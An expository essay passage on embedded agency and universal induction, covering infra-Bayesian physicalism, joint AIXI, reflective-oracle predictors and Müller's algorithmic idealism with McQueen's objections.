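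Soares illustrates the problem with a game. A box holds ten prizes. Each agent may take one, but an agent that performs a very demanding calculation can open the box and take all ten. The box also contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. The result depends on how hard the agent thinks and on which action it chooses. A model in which the world receives only the agent's chosen actions cannot represent the heat.

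A predictor may also need more computation than any world it considers. Suppose it considers only programs of limited length that run for at most $t$ steps between observations. To consider them all, it must run for more than $t$ steps between observations, and so must any world that computes it. The predictor therefore gives probability zero to every world that contains it, including the real one. A bridge rule can't fix this, because the correct world isn't among the hypotheses the rule is applied to. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* constructs a universal predictor that belongs to its own class of hypotheses.

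## Agents that appear in their own hypotheses

Researchers who put an agent inside its own hypotheses need something other than a bridge rule to connect it to its evidence.

Kosoy made an early attempt in 2014 with a family of intelligence measures that still took the sensors as given. Each measure scores the programs that could run on an abstract robot with fixed input channels. It also fixes a vocabulary for the robot's goals, such as the terms of classical physics, and every hypothesis must produce a history in that vocabulary. If the universe is quantum mechanical, a good hypothesis must include both quantum mechanics and an account of how classical events emerge from it, and both parts add to its complexity.

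The camera and microphone robots have different input channels, so each would need its own version of the measure. The observation channel is now part of the robot's specification, and somebody still has to supply it.

### Hypotheses about physics and computation

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), Kosoy and Appel removed the input channels from the hypotheses. A hypothesis in their theory is a joint belief about the physical state of the universe and the outputs of programs. A "computational universe" assigns an output to every program on some list. In one computational universe, a program that calculates the millionth digit of π outputs 5, and in another it outputs 7. Only one is correct, but an agent that hasn't done the calculation doesn't know which.

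The two parts of the belief are usually connected. For example, if a computer runs the program and displays the result, a hypothesis about that computer links the digit on the screen to the program's output. Each hypothesis may have its own physical vocabulary, so one can describe tennis balls and another quantum fields.

Kosoy and Appel represent such a belief by a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent judges each policy by its worst expected result over the set. In Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy motivates this with the example of a bit stream in which the even-numbered bits follow a learnable rule and the odd-numbered bits match none of the agent's hypotheses. A Bayesian who treats the odd bits as fair coin flips may fail to learn the rule for the even bits, because bad predictions of the odd bits distort the weights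 of the hypotheses. A set of distributions can be precise about the even bits and allow anything for the odd ones.

### The bridge transform

The bridge transform is a mathematical operation that determines which programs the universe runs under a given hypothesis. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the universe's physical state would be different had the program's output been different.

Take a robot whose program receives the observation "the lamp is lit" and outputs 0 to raise its left arm or 1 to raise its right arm. Suppose a hypothesis has no opinion about the output but gives these probabilities for what happens physically:

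| Physical outcome | If the output is 0 | If the output is 1 | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left arm up | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Right arm up | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Arms jammed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The last column adds up to 0.3, the overlap between the two distributions. Kosoy and Appel prove that, in a case like this, the probability that the universe is *not* running the program is at most the overlap.

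To see why, we need the definition. The bridge transform considers triples $(y, \alpha, x)$, where $y$ is a computational universe, $x$ is a physical state and $\alpha$ is the set of computational universes that the physical state leaves open. With one program, $\alpha$ can be {0}, {1} or {0, 1}, and {0, 1} means that the universe isn't running the program. The transformed hypothesis contains every assignment of weights to the triples that passes two tests:

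1. The actual computational universe $y$ always belongs to $\alpha$.
2. If we replace each $y$ by another computational universe, in any way we like, and discard the triples in which the replacement is not in $\alpha$, the remaining weights still fit the original hypothesis. They may add up to less than one.

Let $m(x)$ be the weight on outcome $x$ together with $\alpha$ = {0, 1}. If we replace every output by 0, none of this weight disappears, so $m(x)$ can't exceed the probability of $x$ in the first column of the table. If we replace every output by 1, it can't exceed the probability in the second column either. So $m(x)$ is at most the smaller of the two probabilities, and its total over all $x$ is at most 0.3.

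The robot uses this to find itself. A program can have access to its own source code, and the robot's source code turns a history of observations and actions into a new action. If the universe runs this code on the input "the lamp is lit", the hypothesis predicts that the robot will see a lit lamp. If the two columns of the table were identical, the hypothesis would make no such prediction.

Learning then follows from the choice of a policy. Suppose that two hypotheses have equal weight. In one the lamp is lit and the universe runs the robot's code on "lit", and in the other it is dark and the universe runs the code on "dark". The robot's expected loss is

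$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,L_{\text{lit}}(\text{action on "lit"}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,L_{\text{dark}}(\text{action on "dark"}).$$

The robot's action on seeing "lit" appears only in the first term. So when it sees a lit lamp, it acts as if it had ruled out the dark world, although formally it chose its whole policy in advance and never changed the weights.

This would go wrong if the robot had to consider that someone might be running its code on invented memories. Kosoy and Appel therefore make the robot's choice count only after histories that the universe has actually run it through, step by step from the beginning.

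### From sensors to source code

The camera robot and the microphone robot can now share a prior over hypotheses. One hypothesis might be that the lamp's history was 0011100, and that the universe ran the camera robot's program on 0011100 and the microphone robot's program on 0010010. Each robot looks for its own program running on its own stream, and both streams support this hypothesis. In the earlier example of worlds A and B, the robots disagreed because the camera's bridge rule was 15 bits shorter in B. A physicalist hypothesis has no bridge rule, so the robots no longer have this reason to disagree.

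The complexity penalty for bridge rules could return in another form, because a hypothesis still has to state how physical states depend on the outputs of programs, and this might be easier to state for one robot than for another. Kosoy and Appel expect the penalty to disappear, but they leave the definition of a Solomonoff-like prior for physicalist hypotheses to future work. They also prove their results only for finite sets of states and programs.

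The penalty may hardly matter for a predictor that uses $M$, which can learn a thousand-bit bridge rule with about a thousand bits of log loss. Kosoy and Appel argue that an agent that acts may learn far more slowly. A ten-digit password contains only about 33 bits, but an agent that has to guess it may need ten billion attempts.

They also argue that hypotheses about an agent's own sensory stream give the agent too much importance. If somebody throws a towel over a camera, every pixel goes black. "The laws of physics change when all the pixels are black" is a short addition to a theory of pixels, so AIXI would have to take it seriously. It would be a very long addition to a theory of particles, in which a camera is a complicated object with no special significance.

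The theory still depends on the agent through its source code. Kosoy and Appel explain that, for an agent that cares only about its own experiences, we could rewrite the whole theory as an ordinary prior over observations. But this prior would have to contain the agent's source code to search for it in each possible world. By dominance, an agent that uses $M$ instead loses at most about the description length of its own program, just as an agent that ignored its channel $h$ lost at most about $K(h)$.

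That length may be large. According to Kosoy and Appel, only a complex program can score well on the standard measure of intelligence, which uses a universal prior. An ordinary intelligent agent would therefore give physicalism a low prior probability and need a lot of data to discover it. AIXI could not even represent the hypothesis, because AIXI is not computable and has no finite source code. Kosoy tells Filan that an agent may be able to get around this if it has access to a computer that can run a short version of its program.

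The colour and grue robots illustrate this dependence on source code. Suppose they run identical programs and differ only in their sensors. Up to time $t$, both programs have received the same zeros, so the universe is running one program on one input in two places. The robots must therefore choose the same action. The number of copies makes no difference in this theory, unlike in UDASSA, where thicker wires gave a simulated person more weight.

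Suppose also that both robots know that both exist. If the later emeralds are green, the universe will run the program on a further 0 in the colour robot and on a further 1 in the grue robot. If they are blue, it will run the program on a further 0 in the grue robot and on a further 1 in the colour robot. Neither symbol is evidence about the emeralds, so the robots continue to agree after $t$, but neither can learn the colour of the later emeralds from its own sensor.

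If an engineer instead moved the grue robot's switch from the sensor into the program, the two robots would have different source code but receive the same raw readings from their light detectors. Each would know from its own code how its program processes those readings, and both could learn that the later emeralds are green. So what a physicalist robot can learn depends on where its sensor ends and its program begins.

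Kosoy hopes to prove that physicalists in the same universe agree, by analogy with the economist Robert Aumann's theorem that people with the same prior can't knowingly disagree. Kosoy argues that Aumann's theorem does not cover agents that apply $M$ to their own streams, because each agent's prior is defined from its own point of view. The physicalist version was only a conjecture when Kosoy described it to Filan. Two physicalists would also need to agree on which programs the universe runs, and Kosoy and Appel leave open whether there is an objective fact about that.

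### The monotonicity problem

The bridge transform can show that the universe is running a program but never that it isn't, because a more detailed description of the same physics might reveal further computations. In the table above, the robot's program runs with probability at least 0.7, and the transformed hypothesis also allows that probability to be 1. A theory of tennis balls leaves out whatever their atoms are computing, and quantum field theory may also leave out something smaller.

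An agent that prepares for the worst case therefore can't usefully want a program not to run, because in the worst case the program always runs. Kosoy and Appel conclude that the agent's losses must never increase when more programs run, which they call the monotonicity principle. A selfish agent that obeys it must regard death as the worst possible outcome and can never object to extra copies of itself, since only the best-off copy counts. An unselfish agent can't prefer an empty universe to one full of suffering.

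Many people do have such preferences. Kosoy and Appel think it most plausible that perfect physicalists must obey the principle but that humans are not perfect physicalists, because there was no evolutionary need for them to be. The theory would then need an addition to describe humans, perhaps one that predicts which of several copies a person will experience being.

Alternatively, the formalism may be wrong. We could assume that as few programs run as the hypothesis allows, which would remove the principle. But then a more detailed description of physics would no longer reliably give more detailed conclusions about which programs run, and Kosoy and Appel expect this to interfere with learning.

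Another reply is that no living agent has experienced death, so a reasonable prior leaves some probability for an afterlife, which makes death look better than the worst possible life. But this reply seems to poorly describe someone who is sure that death is the end and still prefers it to years of torture. The remaining option is to accept the principle and its consequences.

In a review about a year later, Kosoy still considered this the strongest objection to the theory, and knew of no solution that did not require accepting something strange. The objection is also hard to separate from the theory's main attraction, which is that its hypotheses are not tied to the vocabulary of a particular agent's sensors. Each hypothesis can instead describe physics in any vocabulary, at any level of detail, but this freedom also prevents the agent from ever ruling out further computations.

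### One distribution for actions and percepts

A more modest change to AIXI keeps its sensors but stops treating its actions as inputs from outside the world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies "joint AIXI", which applies the universal prior to the whole record $a_1e_1a_2e_2\dots$ of actions and percepts, where each percept is an observation and a reward. Joint AIXI still chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, but its hypotheses now predict these actions too.

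This turns the agent's own actions into evidence. Suppose two universes are equally likely at first. The lamp is on in one, where the robot moves with probability 0.9, and off in the other, where it moves with probability 0.1. Moving has no effect on the lamp. After the robot moves, joint AIXI gives a probability of 0.9 that the lamp is on, whereas AIXI would stay at 0.5.

Joint AIXI can fail to learn a very simple environment in which each percept repeats the action before it. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some sequences of actions, the probability it assigns to the correct percept does not converge to 1, and the product of these probabilities tends to zero, so its total log loss on the percepts is infinite. AIXI's loss is bounded in the same environment, because "repeat the action" is one of its hypotheses and keeps a positive weight whatever the actions are.

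This is consistent with the log-loss guarantee, which covers the whole record. One competing predictor treats the actions as fair coin flips and the percepts as exact copies, and it loses one bit per cycle. The universal prior's total loss can exceed that predictor's by at most a constant number of bits. So if its loss on the percepts grows without limit, it must lose fewer bits on the actions than the competing predictor does, by almost the same amount.

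The failure disappears if joint AIXI rescales its probabilities for the next symbol to add up to one. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the rescaled version learns every deterministic computable environment, even if an adversary chooses the actions. So the original version never came to expect the wrong percept in the copying environment, and the probability missing from the correct percept belonged to programs that stop printing.

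The negative result also assumes the worst possible actions, which joint AIXI might never choose. Wyeth and Hutter treat the actions as adversarial because joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so no hypothesis describes its behaviour exactly. Whether rescaling also works in random environments is an open question.

Under joint prediction, an agent's record contains motor commands as well as sensor readings, so two robots with the same camera but different motors apply the universal prior to different strings. They share a prior only in the sense that both use the same function.

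Wyeth and Hutter also mention a far more radical proposal by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, in which the agent is just some of the bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. The prior then has no interface to depend on. But Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little about the agent.

### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also uses one distribution for actions and percepts, but ensures that the agent's behaviour is among its hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a "universe", a program that prints the agent's actions and percepts. The programs can consult an oracle, a source of answers that no ordinary program could compute. The oracle answers questions of the form "After history $h$, is the probability that the next bit is $b$ greater than $p$?" This probability is the agent's own prediction,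 averaged over all these programs.

The definition is circular, because the programs use the oracle and the oracle describes the average of the programs. The paper proves that a consistent oracle exists. A related construction, the reflective oracle, shows how such an oracle can avoid paradox. A program could query the oracle about whether the program will print a 1 with probability greater than ½, then print a 0 if the answer is yes and a 1 if the answer is no. Either definite answer would be wrong. But the oracle can answer at random when the probability is exactly ½, and the program then prints a 1 half the time.

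An agent with such an oracle can predict a world that contains itself and other agents like it. If the true universe is among its hypotheses, its predictions of its own actions and percepts converge with probability one to the true probabilities.

The prior also connects what the agent does with what others do. Let $\pi$ be the agent's policy, $\nu$ its environment and $\lambda$ the universe that combines them. The paper measures their similarity by approximately

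$$K(\pi) + K(\nu) - K(\lambda),$$

plus a constant. If the policy takes 1,000 bits, an environment that contains a copy of the agent takes 1,100, and the two together take 1,150 because the description can reuse the policy, the similarity is about 950 bits. The paper proves that, for every universal machine, some pairs of policies and environments are as similar as we like. Under a universal prior, an agent's actions can therefore be evidence about other agents.

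This can change what the agent does. Suppose two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A player who thinks the other will make the same choice with probability $q$ expects $3q$ from cooperating and $5 - 4q$ from defecting. This player cooperates if $q$ is above 5/7, even though neither choice affects the other.

The paper shows that if the players of an endlessly repeated game all use the same distribution over universes, their behaviour approaches an equilibrium that takes their true similarities into account. But the theorem requires every player to observe every action, so that they all have the same history. In the general case, players have private percepts, and each player's universes describe only what that player does and observes. Their beliefs then need to be accurate only about what actually happens,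 and the paper shows that suitable beliefs can justify any deterministic policies. These beliefs work like the dogmatic prior that kept AIXI from exploring.

The choice of oracle determines whether agents can have different priors. The oracle described above answers questions about a single universal prior, so every agent that consults it must use that prior. Reflective oracles answer questions about any program, so agents with different priors can use the same oracle. But even when all agents must use the same prior, each applies it to its own history.

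It also depends on how that history is written in bits, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose a sensor reports "dark", "dim" or "bright". One designer writes these as 0, 10 and 11, and another writes them as 10, 0 and 11. A universe that prints fair coin flips gives "dark" a probability of 1/2 under the first code and 1/4 under the second.

The paper describes universes that contain several agents, and it obtains a single agent's universe by keeping only that agent's actions and percepts. This step is an observation channel, so two robots could share a universal prior over their joint history and each pass it through their own channel. Each channel has a computable right inverse, which fills in the other robot's part with constant symbols, so by the earlier result both induced priors would still dominate every computable measure. After exchanging records, the robots would agree about what either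 of them will observe next. They would still have no probability for the lamp, because a joint history contains only what the robots do and observe.

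## Starting from the observer instead of the world

A joint history of what two robots do and observe doesn't include objects such as lamps. In *Algorithmic idealism* (2024), the physicist Markus Müller builds a theory on records of this kind without assuming any objects at the start. He asks what an observer should expect to experience next instead of what is true of the world. The theory takes the observer's momentary state as basic and uses universal induction to determine the probability of the next state. A physical world appears only as a summary of how such states tend to change.

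Müller's slides for the talk *Information-theoretic idealism* motivate the idea with a thought experiment in which infinitely capable scientists receive the Earth, frozen and removed from the universe. Using the information in it, they could build new surroundings in which the Earth's future would be almost the same as if it had never been removed. In that sense, the information in the Earth specifies a plausible version of the rest of the universe, and Müller thinks the same holds for smaller structures.

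### Two postulates and a model made of bits

McQueen and Müller give the current wording of the theory's two postulates, which amount to this:

1. **Self states.** There is a countably infinite set of patterns that one can be at a given subjective moment. Everything about a first person at that moment, including their past and future, depends only on the pattern.
2. **State transition.** Someone in self state $x$ will be in another self state $y$ next. Which one is random, and its likelihood is what a universal method of induction would give it.

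A self state includes unconscious memories as well as experiences, and it need not be conscious at all. The usual view treats a person as a pattern in a particular brain at a particular place. Müller drops the brain and the place, so the pattern is "unembedded". The likelihoods of moving from one self state to another are objective chances, not anybody's beliefs. An insect crawling over the edge of a table has a high chance of moving to a state of falling, even if it can't form an expectation.

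Solomonoff's prior was a tool for predicting an unknown process, and Müller turns it into the law that the observer's states obey. Some of the theory's predictions concern private experiences that nobody else can check, such as whether a person will wake up in a computer simulation. In an updated *Algorithmic Idealism*, Müller (2026) argues that the theory's success with ordinary physics would be evidence for these predictions too.

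The *bit model* makes the postulates precise. Each self state is a finite string of bits, and an observer in state $x$ moves to $x0$ or $x1$. The chance of the bit $b$ is

$$P_U(b \mid x) = \frac{M_U(xb)}{M_U(x0)+M_U(x1)},$$

which is the universal prior on machine $U$, rescaled so that the two chances add up to one. Because the string only grows, the observer never forgets anything. Müller (2019), in *Law without law*, calls the model deficient for this reason, and McQueen and Müller still treat it as preliminary.

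### Which re-encodings leave the theory unchanged

A brain isn't a string of bits, so somebody has to choose how to write self states down. Müller allows any map $\varphi$ from finite strings to finite strings that meets these conditions:

- It pairs the strings off one to one, and programs can compute both $\varphi$ and its inverse.
- It leaves the empty string unchanged.
- It preserves one-bit extensions: for every $x$, $\{\varphi(x0), \varphi(x1)\} = \{\varphi(x)0, \varphi(x)1\}$.

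The last condition means that $\varphi$ sends the two possible successors of $x$ to the two possible successors of $\varphi(x)$, in either order. After each history, such a map can only swap 0 and 1 or leave them unchanged. Converting the lamp's states into clicks swaps 0 and 1 whenever the lamp was on a second earlier. The condition does not cover a change between the two codes for "dark", "dim" and "bright", because the codes give the same report different numbers of bits.

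Müller proves that every such map leaves the set of all priors $P_U$, one for each universal machine, unchanged. A map may change a single prior, but only into another member of the set, because re-encoding amounts to a change of machine, as with the lamp and the clicks. This fits the earlier rule that only statements true for every universal machine count as predictions. Müller adds that the machine must stay fixed as new bits arrive.

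This makes Müller's theory less definite than quantum mechanics, which gives one probability for each result of a measurement. Müller's theory gives a set of probabilities, and Müller holds that there is no further fact about which one is correct.

### What follows about the next emerald

The grue recoding, which inverts every symbol after the first $n$ = 982,093, meets all of Müller's conditions, so the theory can't treat the colour robot's symbols as the natural ones.

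Let $U$ be an ordinary machine, and let $V$ run $U$ and invert every output bit after the first $n$. By the earlier calculation, after $n$ zeros

$$P_U(0 \mid 0^n) \approx 1 - 2^{-29}, \qquad P_V(0 \mid 0^n) = P_U(1 \mid 0^n) \approx 2^{-29}.$$

Both machines are universal, so the theory predicts neither a 0 nor a 1.

The earlier bound for a sensor stuck at zero still limits how often a switch is likely. If a program that prints zeros forever is 6 bits long, the probabilities of a 1 at each step add up to at most about 4.2 over an endless run of zeros, so the probability can reach ½ at most eight times. The limit varies by machine but is always finite.

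But since some machine makes a switch likely at any given time, nothing follows about $t$ in particular.

Müller discusses Goodman's puzzle using two tests. The first checks whether the newest bit is 1, and the second gives the same answer through step $N$ and the opposite answer afterward. A theorem in the same paper applies to both tests. It shows that a computable regularity will probably persist if it has held for long enough and the next bit can always continue it. Müller adds that at step $N$ we should expect the first test to keep succeeding because it is simpler. The first test is simpler on $U$, but the second can be simpler on $V$, so only the theorem counts as a prediction by Müller's own rule.

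### How a world appears

Let $W$ be a computable world, possibly a random one, together with a pointer. The pointer is a program that locates a growing string in the world, for example by tracking one brain over several years. Together they determine a law $\mu_W$, which gives the chance of each next bit in that string. Müller proves that, with probability at least $2^{-K(\mu_W)}$,

$$P(b \mid x_1 \dots x_n) - \mu_W(b \mid x_1 \dots x_n) \to 0 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty.$$

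In the proof, let $S$ be the set of streams on which the universal predictions converge to those of $\mu_W$. By Solomonoff's convergence theorem, a stream drawn from $\mu_W$ belongs to $S$ with probability one. By dominance, $P$ assigns every set of streams at least $2^{-K(\mu_W)}$ times the probability that $\mu_W$ assigns it, so $P$ assigns $S$ a probability of at least $2^{-K(\mu_W)}$.

In ordinary induction, some process produces the stream and the predictor learns that process's law. Here the stream comes from $P$, and the theorem concerns the chance that it will look as if it came from $W$. $M$ is, within a constant factor, a weighted average of all predictors, and drawing a stream from an average is like drawing a law and then drawing a stream from that law. Short laws have more weight, so an observer is more likely to seem to live in a simple world. The theorem guarantees a 20-bit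 law a chance of about one in a million and a 30-bit law about one in a billion.

For a world like ours, the guaranteed probability is almost zero. If known physics takes 160,000 bits to describe, as Hutter guessed, the bound is $2^{-160{,}000}$, and including the pointer, which is another name for a bridge rule, makes it even smaller. The theory requires the many possible laws to have a large combined probability, and Müller does not know whether an observer's chances converge to *some* computable law with probability one. He suspects that a weaker form of lawfulness always appears, because regularities that persist should fit together into one statistical law.

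### Seeing what a friend will see

Suppose Alice's chances have converged to those of a world $W$, and $W$ contains a second growing record, which belongs to her friend Bob. There are now two chances that Bob will see the sun rise tomorrow. The law of $W$ gives $P_{\text{3rd}}$, the chance that Alice will see Bob see the sunrise. Applying the universal prior to Bob's self state gives $P_{\text{1st}}$, Bob's own chance of seeing it. In ordinary physics these are the same chance, but in Müller's theory their agreement needs a proof.

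Müller proves that if Bob's record grows forever and never loses a bit, the two chances converge with $P_{\text{3rd}}$-probability one. This follows from Solomonoff's theorem because $P_{\text{3rd}}$ is computable.

For records of finite length, McQueen and Müller state that the two chances nearly agree if

$$K(x) \gg K(P_{\text{3rd}}),$$

where $x$ is Bob's self state. The idea is that a state far more complex than the law describing it contains enough evidence to reveal that law. They expect the people we normally meet to satisfy this condition.

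The emerald robots show that the condition isn't sufficient. Suppose a fair coin is flipped after every emerald, both robots also record the result, and each robot's record is its whole self state. Just before the switch, both robots have the same record, which contains 982,093 zeros and as many coin flip results. Its description length is close to a million bits, while the law for either robot might take a hundred bits.

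If Alice's world contains only green emeralds, she will certainly see the colour robot receive a 0 and the grue robot receive a 1. But the robots share one self state, so they have the same first-person chance $p$ of receiving a 0. This differs from the third-person chance by $1-p$ for the colour robot and by $p$ for the grue robot, so the difference is ½ or more for at least one of them, whichever universal machine we choose.

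The record is complex only because of the coin flips, which carry no information about the switch. Müller's informal argument for the condition also requires every rival law to be much more complex than the true one or to explain the record much worse. The grue robot's case does not meet this requirement, because "always 0" is simpler than the true law on an ordinary machine and explains the record equally well.

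### Probabilistic zombies

Müller calls Bob, as Alice sees him, a probabilistic zombie when the first-person and third-person chances differ greatly. Alice sees Bob go through events that someone in Bob's state had little chance of experiencing next. The term doesn't mean that Bob lacks consciousness. The Bob whom Alice talks to still represents a self state, and what it is like to be in that state doesn't depend on Alice. In the example above, at least one of the robots is a probabilistic zombie for Alice at the moment of the switch.

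Müller expects this to happen whenever Bob's state is much simpler than the law that describes it. He argues that a short program can reproduce such a state and then continue it differently. This program has more weight than the law of Alice's world, so it has more influence on what Bob experiences next. Müller offers this as a reasonable conjecture and does not prove it.

Death is another exception. In one of Müller's examples, a meteorite has a 99% chance of hitting Bob. If it hits, Bob's record ends in Alice's world. But the bit model rescales its probabilities to exclude streams that stop, so Bob must move to some next state, and Alice's world may no longer determine which. Müller calls this subjective immortality. The model implies that Bob would survive with all his memories, which Müller thinks is probably an artefact of leaving out forgetting.

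### Boltzmann brains

In some cosmological models, the universe is so large or long-lived that random fluctuations occasionally assemble a short-lived brain with false memories, called a Boltzmann brain. Suppose a universe contains one ordinary Bob, on a planet, and $10^{90}$ Boltzmann brains in exactly Bob's state $x$.

If Bob considers himself equally likely to be any of them, he should expect his surroundings to dissolve into chaos. He should then distrust his memories of the physics that led him to this conclusion. The physicist Sean Carroll calls such reasoning cognitively unstable, and some cosmologists reject models that contain too many Boltzmann brains.

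For Müller, Bob is the state $x$, which all these brains represent, so he rejects the question of which brain Bob is. McQueen and Müller compare the question to asking whether the number five is really the fingers of the left hand or those of the right. We can still ask whether Bob's next experiences will be ordinary or chaotic, which means comparing $P(z \mid x)$ with $P(y \mid x)$ for ordinary bits $z$ and chaotic bits $y$. Both probabilities depend on how well the new bits continue $x$, not on how many brains there are.

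To show that the ordinary continuation is more probable, Müller considers two pointers to Boltzmann brains. One scans the universe for any record that looks like an observer's. It has a short description but almost no chance of finding $x$. The other searches for $x$ and is certain to find it, but its program must contain a full description of $x$. Müller concludes that neither contributes as much probability as a pointer that follows Bob on the planet.

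The second pointer comes closer than this suggests. The shortest description of $x$ may be a program that simulates Bob's planet and stops after the right number of bits. If it then outputs noise, the program is longer than the ordinary hypothesis only by the instructions for stopping. For a self state of about $10^{15}$ bits, specifying a typical stopping point takes 61 bits in the code used earlier. On an ordinary machine, the chance that chaos begins now is therefore roughly $2^{-61}$, or 1 in $2 \times 10^{18}$, times a factor for the instructions.

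Bob can ignore a chance that small. But it has the same form as the chance of a switch at time $t$, and the same weakness, because for any given $x$ some universal machine makes chaos the likely continuation. The number of brains is irrelevant on every machine, but whether Bob should expect an ordinary next moment depends on the machine. McQueen and Müller advise choosing a prior long before any exotic situation arises, which at least prevents anyone from choosing the machine to suit that situation.

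### McQueen's objections

In 2026, Müller and the philosopher Kelvin McQueen, who believes the external world is fundamental, examined the theory in an adversarial collaboration, a joint paper by opponents.

McQueen first asks what the probabilities refer to. If a self is something extra that jumps from one state to the next, then there is a definite number of selves, but the treatment of Boltzmann brains relied on there being no such number. It would also be unclear who remains in the room when a relative's self makes an unlikely jump into a Boltzmann brain's future.

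Alternatively, a self could be a bundle of connected states, as the philosopher Derek Parfit thought. But Parfit's bundles hold together through continuity in space and time, which unembedded patterns lack. Psychological continuity doesn't pick out a single path either, because the state of reading this sentence has one successor in which you read the next sentence and another in which you read this one again.

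Müller replies that the theory needs only self states. Suppose a machine duplicates Alice, then duplicates each copy, and so on for $n$ rounds, with each copy making different observations. This leaves $2^n$ people who remember being Alice, all equally conscious. No fact in the world determines which of them Alice "really" became. Alice can still use the chance $P(y \mid x)$ to decide what to expect, much as a physicist can use quantum theory without settling what its probabilities mean. Some copies will see unlikely things and reject the theory, but Alice should not expect to be one of them.

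The comparison with quantum theory is limited because no outside observer can check a private chance the way physicists check a quantum one, by repeating an experiment many times and comparing their records. Müller concedes this and agrees that the interpretation of the probabilities needs more work.

McQueen also objects that if an insect's state contains unconscious information about the edge of the table, a Boltzmann brain's state could contain unconscious information about the chaos around it. Chaos would then be a natural continuation of that state, and its probability would not be low.

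Müller answers that random fluctuations leave almost no correlation between a brain and its surroundings, so the vast majority of Boltzmann brains contain no information about their surroundings, conscious or not. Appealing to the majority is odd in a theory that makes the number of brains irrelevant. But the reply is fair against a cosmologist who argues from those numbers, because it shows that they give no reason to expect chaos.

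Müller also concedes that an agent can consciously access only part of its self state, and that published versions of the theory had said too little about how such an agent should form expectations. The theory's chances depend on the whole state, so an agent that uses $P$ as a prior but applies it only to the part it knows may get different numbers.

McQueen had argued that the transition postulate was not well defined. In the joint conclusion, McQueen accepts the weaker finding that both objections are valid but require clarification, not new postulates. The two also agree that the number of Boltzmann brains alone gives no one a reason to believe they are one. They leave readers to decide whether the theory has met the objections.

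### From whose point of view do observers agree?

Müller's set of priors is the same for every observer, and no permitted re-encoding changes it. In this respect it depends less on the agent than any single $M$ does. But the colour and grue robots avoid contradicting each other about the next emerald only because the set gives neither of them a prediction.

Equivalent evidence does not imply that two agents are in the *same world*. The theorem about Alice and Bob starts from a world that Alice's experience has come to resemble, and it covers only observers whose records that world contains. Müller points out that the convergence has probability one from Alice's perspective. The theory has no joint distribution over two observers' states, so it cannot give a probability of agreement that is independent of either observer. Agreement is probable only under the law of one observer's world, and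 only in the long run.

Alice and Bob's agreement is also limited to records. Müller accepts that Alice can describe the external world in different ways that give the same predictions. She and Bob can therefore disagree about the lamp's color even if they agree about everything either of them will observe, like the designers whose camera could not tell a red lamp from a blue one.
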